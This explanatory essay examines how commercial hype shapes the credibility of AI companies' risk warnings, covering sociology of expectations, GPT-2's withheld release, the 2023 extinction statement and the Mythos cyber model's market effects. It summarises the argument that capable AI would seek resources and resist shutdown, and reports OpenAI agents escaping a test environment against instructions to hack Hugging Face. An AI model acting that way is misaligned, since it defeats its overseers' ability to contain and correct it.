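# How commercial hype affects the credibility of warnings about AI risk

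## Why promises and warnings about a new technology are hard to separate

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As of late 2026, they sell their systems to consumers and businesses while working on stronger ones. Their leaders also issue risk warnings, which are public claims that the technology may cause serious harm, in some cases human extinction. They have done both for several years. In February 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the transition to superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people, as perhaps "the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". *Ask Me Anything! 😈 How ChatGPT Got Hyped Into Being*, a study of chatbot hype by the political scientist Jascha Bareis, opens with that line, but someone could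 also use it to argue that OpenAI takes the danger seriously.

Hype is a surge of attention and inflated claims that attracts money, talent or political support to a technology. Credibility is how far an audience believes a speaker, which depends on how competent and honest the speaker seems. Hype can damage the credibility of AI warnings mostly by making the people who give them seem less honest. If a warning sounds like a sales pitch, listeners have a reason to doubt the speaker, whatever the evidence.

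The overlap between promising and warning is older than AI. The sociology of expectations, which studies how statements about a technology's future shape what people fund, build and regulate now, has dealt with it since the 1990s. *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise* (Dandurand, Claveau and colleagues, 2020), which sums up the field, defines expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities", a definition taken from *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). They are "real-time" because even a forecast about 2035 is made today, to people who can act on it today. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) accordingly proposed studying who uses a forecast, and for what, instead of whether it will come true.

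The definition covers fear as well as hope. Dandurand and colleagues call expectations positive when they evoke optimism and negative when they evoke pessimism. Some forecasts can be either, depending on the listener. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Hendrix (2026) opens a podcast by playing Elon Musk's prediction that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026. The same claim about capability is an opportunity to an investor and a threat to a worried citizen.

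### How a forecast affects the present

Sociologists call expectations "performative" because describing a future can help to bring it about. Nerlich (2017) explains that when people portray a future, others invest in it, and the investment helps to make it real. Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* draws on the sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 example of a bank that fails because depositors hear it will fail and withdraw their savings. This prediction was a warning, so pessimistic expectations can fulfil themselves too. Expectations about a technology come true through use. More users bring more learning, lower costs and more compatible products, while alternatives that nobody supported early stop being viable. Joly gives the example of agricultural research, where investment in genetically modified plants shut out ecological farming methods that might have done a great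 deal of good.

Joly also explains how danger becomes part of a promise. A promoter has to establish a problem before offering a solution, and the more urgent the problem, the more attractive the solution. In the 1980s promoters of genetically modified crops presented them as the answer to world hunger, and later to global warming as well. A US commerce official argued in 2004 that halting nanotechnology would be unethical because of the ills it could cure. Promoters also commonly create urgency by describing a race in which latecomers get nothing. In all these cases the threat (hunger, disease, a foreign competitor) comes from outside the technology. An AI developer can also present the technology itself as dangerous and its own careful version as the remedy.

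### The promise-requirement cycle

A promise that people accept also creates obligations. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) followed a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race for high-definition television, and concluded that promises turn into requirements. Later writers call this process the promise-requirement cycle. It begins when promoters make a promise general enough to appeal to many people. Funders who accept it give the work a protected period, with money and little demand for results. During that period the funders, users and regulators translate the promise into specific requirements for performance, cost and timing, which the promoters must then meet. The funders compare the results with these requirements, and the promoters strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise before the next round.

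Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, adds that results can fall far short of the original promise as long as they are convincing enough to secure new funding. But investors sometimes abandon a project that has delivered, because it does not look lucrative enough or because it bothers established interests. Other fields keep their funding and standing without ever producing the promised breakthrough. Audétat attributes this to popularity, since funders still find a promise compelling when the public keeps talking about it, whether with enthusiasm or alarm.

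Warnings can create obligations in much the same way as promises. A government that comes to believe powerful and dangerous AI is coming must respond, whether by paying for safety research, regulating, or developing the technology before a rival does. Warnings are harder to check, however. Funders can check a promised product on the agreed date, but a warning of catastrophe usually has no date. Nobody can hold the speaker to it before the catastrophe happens, unless the speaker has named some earlier sign to watch for.

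The consultancy Gartner sells a chart of a familiar pattern, the "hype cycle", in which enthusiasm for a technology rises fast on thin results and then collapses when the promises fail. Funders then either leave or settle for more modest uses. Dandurand and colleagues accept the rough pattern but call Gartner's chart inconsistent and ambiguous. Brown and Michael also see the underlying story as circular, because people infer that a technology is young from the high hopes around it and then explain those hopes by its youth.

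Their own evidence came from interviews about xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. In the early 1990s genetic engineering seemed about to solve rejection, and one leading British company expected to run clinical trials in 1996. A decade later, researchers, surgeons and a regulator all described early optimism followed by setbacks. Scientists had overcome the first immune barrier only to meet others. One kidney surgeon admitted that he and many colleagues "did not realise it was going to be a long haul". The interviewees disagreed about the next big promise, stem cells. The surgeon did not expect obstacles on the same scale. A biotechnology researcher from the Roslin Institute, a centre of cloning research, predicted the "same brick walls" and blamed the need to raise money, saying "the pressure is to hype". In this small sample, the people closest to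 laboratory work drew a general lesson from the disappointment, while most prospective users did not.

Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs gain at once from a rising share price, while investors, patients and policymakers bear the later failure, so little restrains the next exaggeration. In March 2024, however, surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient. The promise of the 1990s was badly wrong about when such a transplant would happen, but not about whether it was possible.

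### Who doubts and who is certain

Brown and Michael use the "certainty trough" to explain why some people believed in xenotransplantation more than others. The idea comes from Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who published *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of nuclear missile guidance, in 1990. The trough is a curve that plots doubt about a piece of knowledge against distance from the people who produce it. The producers doubt a good deal because they know from the laboratory how much can go wrong. Committed users, who rely on the knowledge but didn't produce it, doubt least and form the low point of the curve. Doubt rises again among outsiders, some of whom back a competing technology while others object on moral, economic or political grounds.

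Scientists who run companies seem to break the pattern, because they make confident claims about research they know closely. Brown and Michael argue that these scientists have doubts as researchers but speak with a user's certainty as entrepreneurs, when they use the research to attract investment. They think people switch between the two roles without feeling any contradiction. The trough also changes over time. Fewer and fewer people remained certain about xenotransplantation as it ran into trouble.

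On this curve, the researchers who train and test AI systems would sit at the near edge, where doubt is high. Executives who cite that research to investors would sit in the trough, along with corporate customers who have committed budgets based on it. Critics from other disciplines or rival schools of AI would sit at the far edge. This is an extrapolation, and it is hard to apply because there are at least two claims to be certain about: that AI systems will become as capable as their developers expect, and that people will be able to control them. An executive who warns of catastrophe is confident of the first and doubtful of the second, and so belongs in the trough on one question and at its edge on the other. An outside critic who thinks the capabilities are exaggerated will mainly notice the executive's confidence in them, and may take the warning for another product claim.

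The curve shows how confident people are, but not who is right. Dandurand and colleagues note that specialists in a technology often forecast its social effects badly because they lack expertise in the fields where it will be used, and that they tend to underestimate how hard it is to make a system work outside a controlled setting. These weaknesses would affect a researcher's forecast of mass unemployment as much as a forecast of abundance.

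### Criti-hype, and a dispute about hype

Critics of a technology can share its promoters' certainty about how much it will change. In the 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology and society, gave the name "criti-hype" to criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them into dangers. Brown (2003) had already observed in *Hope Against Hype* that inflated expectations in biotechnology fed the fears of its opponents. Bareis uses a related phrase from David Brock, "wishful worries", for problems it would be nice to have, compared with the ones people actually face. Vinsel was writing about critics, but other writers have since applied "criti-hype" to AI companies' own warnings.

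Audétat's main example is the spread of fears that automation would eliminate jobs. In September 2013, two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated how susceptible 702 occupations were to automation and concluded that 47% of US jobs were at risk. By January 2014, a headline had changed this to 47% of all jobs and added that they "will be automated by 2034". Banks and consultancies then published larger figures. About 200 reports on the future of work appeared between 2013 and 2018, two-thirds of them in the last two years of that period, while a 2014 Pew report in which experts expected new jobs to balance the losses got almost no coverage. Audétat argues that optimistic predictions about technology had by then become too optimistic to believe, and that pessimistic ones drew more attention and, eventually, investment.

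Audétat's claim that warnings can attract investment seems to conflict with the usual view in the field, repeated by Dandurand and colleagues, that strongly negative expectations kill a technology's development. The two can both be true if the effect depends on what people fear. A warning that a technology will fail, or will poison people as a side effect, makes it less promising, while a warning that it will do everyone's job implies that it will work as promised. However, Audétat's evidence for the effect on investment is thin. He describes a sequence of events and interprets it, but doesn't measure what investors read or why they invested.

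The charge of criti-hype also depends on the claims being inflated, and that can change as the technology improves. Audétat lists machines that could hold a conversation among the assumptions that Frey and Osborne "took for granted". ChatGPT was released two days before the journal accepted his article on 2 December 2022.

Recent work in the field called hype studies has the same problem. Bareis and the sociologist Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, who co-founded a group for "critical hype studies" after a conference in 2024, treat hype as an exercise of power by people with unusual access to an audience. Bareis defines hype as involving exaggeration for opportunistic ends. The people who drive it, "hypers", resemble what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a bullshitter, someone who, unlike a liar, does not care whether a statement is true. Scholars closer to van Lente's tradition think hype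 serves a purpose in innovation, because new technologies need money and coordination before anyone can prove they work, and shared expectations supply both. Some of these scholars want to study what hype does without deciding beforehand whether it is true or false.

The second approach is safer for judging AI warnings. If hype is exaggerated by definition, then calling a warning hype assumes that it is exaggerated, which still needs to be shown. Bareis studied company websites, public statements by prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* articles. This material can show that doom and salvation appear side by side in the coverage, but not that the speakers were indifferent to the truth. The critical scholars still make a reasonable point about attention. Bareis told Hendrix that even criticizing a sensational claim helps to stage it and takes up space that other problems might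 have had.

### True, sincere and profitable

Arguments about AI warnings often confuse three questions: whether the warning is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether somebody gains from it. Any combination of answers is possible. The surgeon who expected pig organs within a few years was sincere but wrong about the timing, and the expectation brought a great deal of money into the field. Frey and Osborne were academics with no AI product to sell, but according to Audétat, their estimate helped an industry that had many. Someone who repeats a warning purely for effect, in Frankfurt's sense, may still be right.

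Whether a warning about AI is true, whether the speaker believes it and whether the speaker profits from it are separate questions that need different evidence. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe depends on what the systems can do and how well people can control them. Evidence of sincerity, if there is any, comes from private documents and from what the speaker gives up by acting on the warning. Whether the speaker profits depends on whether the warning attracts customers or investors, or leads to rules that favour one firm over another. A company's revenue therefore answers part of the question about profit. It bears on sincerity only indirectly, because people often believe what is in their financial interest, and it has no direct bearing on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

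Listeners mix the questions up because few of them can check a claim about a technology that does not exist yet, so they judge the person making it. The historian of science Steven Shapin, whom Joly quotes, lists what can make a scientific claim credible, including plausibility, reputation, whether an audience can attribute bias to the claimant, and what the claimant risks by speaking. Sceptics are open to the same scrutiny. Brown and Michael observe that the researcher who predicted that stem cell research would hit brick walls was also making it harder for the field to win allies.

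## How a warning about AI can also sell AI

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, summed up the critics' view of AI warnings when he joked in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that if AI can wipe out civilization, "it can surely handle some work emails".

For a warning to sell AI in this way, several things have to happen in order, and the process can fail at any step. Listeners have to conclude from the danger that the technology is powerful. Journalists have to carry the warning to people who would never read a company's research. Investors, customers, job applicants and officials each have to decide that the power matters to them. Then the company has to persuade them that it is the right supplier, usually on the grounds that it takes the danger seriously. The speaker can be sincere throughout, and Serazio accepts that the risks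 can be real and the sales effect unintended.

### From danger to power

A warning that AI could kill everyone implies that AI could become very capable. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so it may pursue something else. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a capable system would tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown. If it could also improve its own intelligence, it might become too good at planning, persuasion and finding security flaws for anyone to stop it. Most of those abilities would be worth a lot of money in a product that people could control.

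Ramón López de Mántaras, a Spanish AI researcher, thinks the language of such warnings helps sell AI. At a briefing reported in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), he argued that describing models in human terms makes them seem more advanced and autonomous to investors and customers. The writer Richard Seymour makes a related argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He says a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may use "goals" as shorthand for regularities in its output, but people who warn of extinction then treat those goals as real causes that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

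Seymour is right that the word is slippery, but a system can behave dangerously without an inner life. A chess program wants nothing, yet it defends its king and beats nearly everyone. Writing a day after Seymour, Leigh Phillips describes in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) how OpenAI agents left their isolated test environment against instructions and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident shows that a system can get around a restriction whether or not it "wants" anything, though it doesn't show that AI will develop lasting goals hostile to people.

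Some warnings imply very little about general intelligence. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers easily repurposed a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. At the Spanish briefing, Nuria Oliver, who directs the research institute ELLIS Alicante, worried that current tools behave dangerously in ways nobody can predict, a warning that gives customers a reason not to buy them.

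For this reason, sellers of dangerous goods normally deny the danger. Tobacco companies spent decades disputing the link between smoking and cancer. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report that its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport uses the example to argue that AI companies' warnings are absurd. But it also counts against the view that the warnings are advertising, because Ford would never advertise like that.

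Critics reply that a truck's tendency to catch fire has nothing to do with why people buy trucks, while the power that people fear in AI is an extreme form of what the companies sell. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that scaring off customers doesn't matter "when what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises". This argument works well for warnings about superintelligence but badly for a warning that a model deceives its users, which describes a defect, much like a Ford truck catching fire.

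Techdirt also cites another journalist, Joseph Bernstein, who argued that alarm about disinformation supported Facebook's sales pitch to advertisers by portraying the site as able to change people's minds. Yet Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had called the suggestion that fake news on the site influenced the 2016 US election "a pretty crazy idea", even though that suggestion may have made Facebook's product look good.

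### Why alarm travels

Most people hear company warnings through the news, where stories compete for limited attention. Audétat uses this competition to explain why pessimistic stories about AI became so prominent in the 2010s. By the late 1990s, he argues, promises of economic growth no longer excited people, so promoters of new technologies turned to grander promises, such as curing cancer and halting ageing. When audiences stopped believing those, gloomier stories took over. Many computer scientists said the stories about AI were speculative, but their objections took time to reach the public. Audétat adds that people can suspend disbelief when they follow a story about the future, as they do with a novel. Wide coverage of a warning is therefore weak evidence that the public believes it.

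By Audétat's account, the alarm subsided almost overnight in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona and the Cambridge Analytica scandal exposed the misuse of Facebook users' data in political campaigns. If he is right about the timing, vague fears of very capable machines had helped to promote AI, and a death caused by a machine that worked badly made it harder to promote.

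Bareis describes how the press and the companies together built up the excitement about ChatGPT. He identifies four elements:

- Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, although the models only predicted likely sequences of words. OpenAI's landing page invited users to "Ask me anything".
- Users and journalists became fascinated by the chatbots' stranger behaviour. In February 2023 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife.
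- Reporters described a battle between technology giants.
- Prominent figures talked about AI in terms of apocalypse or salvation.

Praise for AI often came with alarm about it. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that ChatGPT was "scary good" and that dangerously strong AI was not far off. Journalists sometimes went further than executives. *Times* reporters wrote of an "A.I. arms race", while Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told Roose that the word "race" concerned him.

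Bareis read 86 *Times* articles closely but did not count how many took each approach, so his study cannot show how typical the alarm was. Geoffrey Hinton and the investor Marc Andreessen, both among his 17 prominent figures, drew attention to AI with different claims about it. Hinton warns of catastrophe, while Andreessen wrote a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".

For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. They found mostly cautious coverage of everyday uses, but the tone was more positive when only a tool's own developers or vendors discussed it. The sample ends five months before ChatGPT appeared, so it is weak evidence about the coverage Bareis studied. Still, the difference in tone suggests that journalists could interrupt the process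 simply by interviewing somebody without a stake in the product.

How much journalists amplify a claim also depends on what scientists need from the public. Audétat cites the sociologist Ulrike Felt's study of how newspapers in four countries covered high-temperature superconductors between 1987 and 1989. Researchers had made an important discovery at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, but Swiss newspapers mostly reported technical details. American newspapers speculated about future applications and competition with Japan. Felt linked the difference to American universities' dependence on public support.

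### What different listeners infer

Serazio thinks investors need AI to be dangerously powerful, because only the most powerful technologies in history could justify putting so much capital into the most valuable companies in history. The technology critic Paris Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), an essay for the news site Zeteo, that tales of "rogue" AI agents and civilizational disaster win press coverage and impress potential investors. Marx considers the companies' own effect on the environment a greater threat.

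Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, offers a reason why this interest might last. He uses "deep hype" to describe promises to transform civilization at some indefinite time, which nobody can check and be disappointed by. An undated warning of extinction is also hard to check. In September 2026, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon named a period when he wrote that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That makes the warning easier to check, but humanity's survival to 2030 would not prove that AI could not have killed everyone.

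Serazio, Marx and Belsunces Gonçalves explain why investors might respond to warnings, which is different from showing that they do. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of extinction had caused the growth in AI funding and found none. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and caused the worry too. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, so he has a position to defend. The dates in Bareis's hostile account support him all the same. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users by February 2023, before that letter or the extinction statement that followed it in May. (The next section takes up what share prices show.)

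Much AI advertising has nothing to do with extinction. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. Companies have shown people using AI to organize book clubs, write a child's fan letter and handle a eulogy. If fear of extinction were the best way to sell a chatbot, commercials would probably use it much more. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes at least one exception, a commercial about asking "hard questions" in which Anthropic raised the possibility of extinction. Anthropic paid to show the public that warning, so in this case the warning was also an advertisement.

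Danger can make a job seem important to a researcher choosing where to work. It can also be a reason to leave, as it was for Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic. Bode (2026) stresses in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that Coxon had been there for only four months.

Governments that believe AI is enormously powerful may conclude that it is too important to leave to the companies that make it. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, suggests that hype may partly explain why the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, reacted so aggressively when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of the company's AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. OpenAI then signed a contract instead. Marcus is guessing at Hegseth's motives, but if he is right, Anthropic was harmed by a belief in AI's power that it had helped encourage.

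### The careful company

Seymour accepts that the AI researchers who warn of extinction are sincere, and says the risk is also their justification for continuing to build AI. They reason that if conscientious people do not develop AI with proper limits, worse people will develop it without limits. Seymour says this fear helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and each new careful company has given the others another competitor to worry about.

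People reasoned this way long before there was an AI industry. Audétat recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard, while fleeing Germany in 1933, read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, about a war fought with atomic bombs. The book encouraged him to continue his work and to warn that the bomb had to be built before the Nazis built it. Szilard had no product to sell, yet his warning was also an argument for making the thing he feared. The story is also a reply to Marx, who compares AI extinction to the plot of a blockbuster science fiction film, since Wells's atomic bombs were science fiction too and real ones followed about thirty years later.

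When a company presents itself as the careful supplier of a dangerous technology, listeners may believe in the danger and reject the supplier. The left-wing magazine *Current Affairs* ran an article headlined *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar drew a similar conclusion when they announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Milder rules might help large companies by burdening their smaller rivals, which is the worry about regulatory capture, but a ban would stop the large companies from selling the product too.

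### GPT-2: withholding a model

OpenAI gave the critics an early example on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The company published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI said it did so because people could misuse the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abusive posts. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

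The announcement displayed the model's abilities alongside the warning. The best-known sample, which OpenAI had picked from ten attempts, was a fluent news story about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The *Guardian* reported that the text generator's creators said it "may be too dangerous to release". Some AI researchers complained that OpenAI was seeking publicity and had made it harder for others to check its results.

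OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full model. OpenAI released its own full model on 5 November and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for text from OpenAI's August version. A detection program could recognize the full model's output about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too unreliable to use alone.

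These results fit two accounts. OpenAI may have exaggerated the danger, since the last increase in model size made the text only slightly more credible and no wave of fake news followed. Or the delay may have been a precaution with few drawbacks that gave researchers nine months to study the model. Nobody can tell from one release what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The kind of harm OpenAI described did arrive with later systems. Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, call AI-generated political propaganda ubiquitous.

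The commercial effect is just as hard to isolate. Soon after the publicity, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But Microsoft had good reasons to want a leading AI laboratory as a cloud computing customer, regardless of what OpenAI had said about fake news. The clearest commercial consequence came in 2020, when OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only as a paid online service. Restricting access was now a way to charge for the model as well as a precaution. OpenAI explained that the service would bring in money and let it cut off people who misused the model.

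### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word sentence that called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, more than 350 people had signed, including Hinton, Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming out" for people who had kept their worries private.

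The critics responded the same day. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signers to someone who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight, and called the statement a bluff. He also told PopSci that most of them meant well. A later article in Scientific American called wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography the real threats from AI. (Whether talk of extinction distracts people from such harms is a question for the section on public opinion.)

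Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the May statement's wording in a speech to the European Parliament that September. Bareis counts this as part of the hype and points out that none of the companies paused development. That is a fair reason to doubt how far the executives were willing to act on what they had signed, although the statement, unlike the March letter, did not ask for a pause. The statement also did not mention any company, product or deadline, so a listener had to supply most of the sales argument.

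The physicist and writer Philip Ball has since claimed in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity, but the history doesn't fit that claim. The mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine that could improve its own intelligence might soon leave people far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of superintelligence came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Seymour's account, in which the idea came first and the founders took it up as a reason to start companies, is more plausible. The companies then gave the worry far more publicity than the people who first raised it could have.

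Many of the signers were academics, politicians and civil society figures who, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, did not share the executives' interests. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely. These signatures make it hard to dismiss the statement as marketing, but they don't remove its sales effect. An endorsement from an independent scientist may do more to convince people that AI is powerful than anything a chief executive says.

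The center later helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing and made developers legally liable for catastrophic harm. According to Bareis, large technology companies lobbied against the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. An organization that mainly wanted to help those companies sell AI would have been unlikely to help draft it.

### The objection from the left

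Seymour and Marx criticize the industry from the left, but some other critics on the left think "hype" is the wrong charge. Blix and Glimmer define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something it can't. They argue that exposing the lie answers only a technical question. They give the example of the US State Department, which has used AI to scan social media and revoke the visas of foreign students. The system makes mistakes, and a critic could say that its makers exaggerated its accuracy. But a government that wants to frighten people out of speaking doesn't need an accurate system, and mistakes may even help because they leave nobody feeling safe.

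Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument about wages. When a company announces that AI will soon do the work of programmers or paralegals, it is making a sales pitch to investors and employers that also threatens the workers. The threat can hold down pay even if the product is mediocre. They compare the product to cheap furniture, which took over much of the market though it was worse than what it replaced. Workers are therefore no better protected if they learn that the claims are exaggerated.

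Phillips objects for a different reason. He admits that the charge of criti-hype seems reasonable after the hype about cryptocurrency and the metaverse and the failed doomsday predictions about overpopulation and the Large Hadron Collider. But he points out that wolves are real in the story of the boy who cried wolf, and that the danger of false alarms is that people stop listening. He thinks that critics who call AI an elaborate autocomplete, as the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna do in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, have not kept up with the evidence. Around the time Phillips was writing, according to SMC Spain, OpenAI announced that it had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and mathematicians accused it of plagiarism. An argument against the warnings that relies on AI being weak becomes less convincing as the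 systems improve.

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* extends the complaint to the left as a whole, which it accuses of refusing to take AI seriously. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who said the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-term future. Achiam works for a company that benefits when people take AI seriously, so Marx could easily answer him. Blix and Glimmer would be harder to answer, because they agree that much of what the companies say is advertising but still think the technology gives employers and governments power over people who never believed the advertising.

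## What warnings have done to investment and share prices

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the growth in AI funding, but too much else happens in a year for annual totals to settle the question. Share prices react within minutes, so they offer a closer test of the claim that warnings benefit AI companies financially.

A warning's likely effect on investors depends on what the company is warning about. Calling a new model dangerously capable may help to sell it, as critics say. But if a chief executive says that development should slow down, investors may expect better models to arrive later and earn less. Anthropic warned about capability in April 2026 and called for a slowdown in September, then sold shares to the public in November.

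### Mythos, a dangerous model with a price

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Mythos could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

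OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 because of possible future misuse, whereas Anthropic could point to discoveries that other people could check. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. The developers had already fixed both. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of a text, so that it could later prove what it had known in April without helping attackers in the meantime.

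Eleven partners got access at once, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, as did more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced.

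This was a sensible way to fix software before attackers got similar tools, but it also gave some of the world's richest customers a free trial. Amazon advertised the model on its cloud platform the same day. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) praised the model's ability to find vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them, the same ability Anthropic had warned about. However, Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside the programme. In October it widened access by letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including a newer Mythos.

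The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos completed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any tasks at that level before April 2025. The institute also simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it thought would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Anthropic's next-best model averaged 16. Mythos failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. No one was defending either network, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target.

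UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos completed more than 85% of the institute's easier "apprentice" tasks, about the same as other leading models. Its advantage was in long attacks, and competitors were close behind. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went well beyond the institute's forecast, which the institute had already raised in February. A newer version of Mythos then completed every simulation.

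Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Meta to start his own company, dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama". *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that he argued smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results and that people were overstating the claims. The independent software developer Simon Willison disagreed about the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026). LeCun's objection is weaker for long attacks, where the institute measured a clear lead for Mythos, than for the single tasks. The institute's results support much of what Anthropic said about the model's capability, but they do not show why Anthropic chose to announce it as it did.

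### Security shares fell before the warning

Investors had learned about Mythos by accident eleven days before the announcement. Kumaresan (2026), in *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*, describes how an unsecured data cache exposed details of the model. ShareCompare (2026) reported that CrowdStrike was down 5.4% and Tenable 8.3% during trading on 27 March. Nath (2026), in *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6% on Claude Mythos poses major risks*, reported that a fund holding cybersecurity shares fell 4.5%.

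Analysts disagreed about whether the fall in cybersecurity shares made sense. ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* (2026) describes a fear that AI would automate threat detection and turn security software into a cheap commodity. The investment bank Stephens thought a model like Mythos might increase the number of attacks, which would give companies more reason to buy protection. The bank Berenberg said the abilities under discussion were not new in principle.

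The leak supports the critics' case in one respect. Investors heard that a model was dangerous and concluded that it was powerful enough to hurt established companies, which is the first step in using a warning to sell AI. They drew this conclusion even though nobody was making a sales pitch. But an ordinary product launch had already hurt share prices more. In February, Anthropic introduced an experimental tool that scans code for flaws and suggests fixes. CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost nearly 10% in the sell-off that followed, according to B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026). The launch convinced investors, without any warning of danger, that Anthropic could compete with security companies.

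### September 2026: the call to slow down

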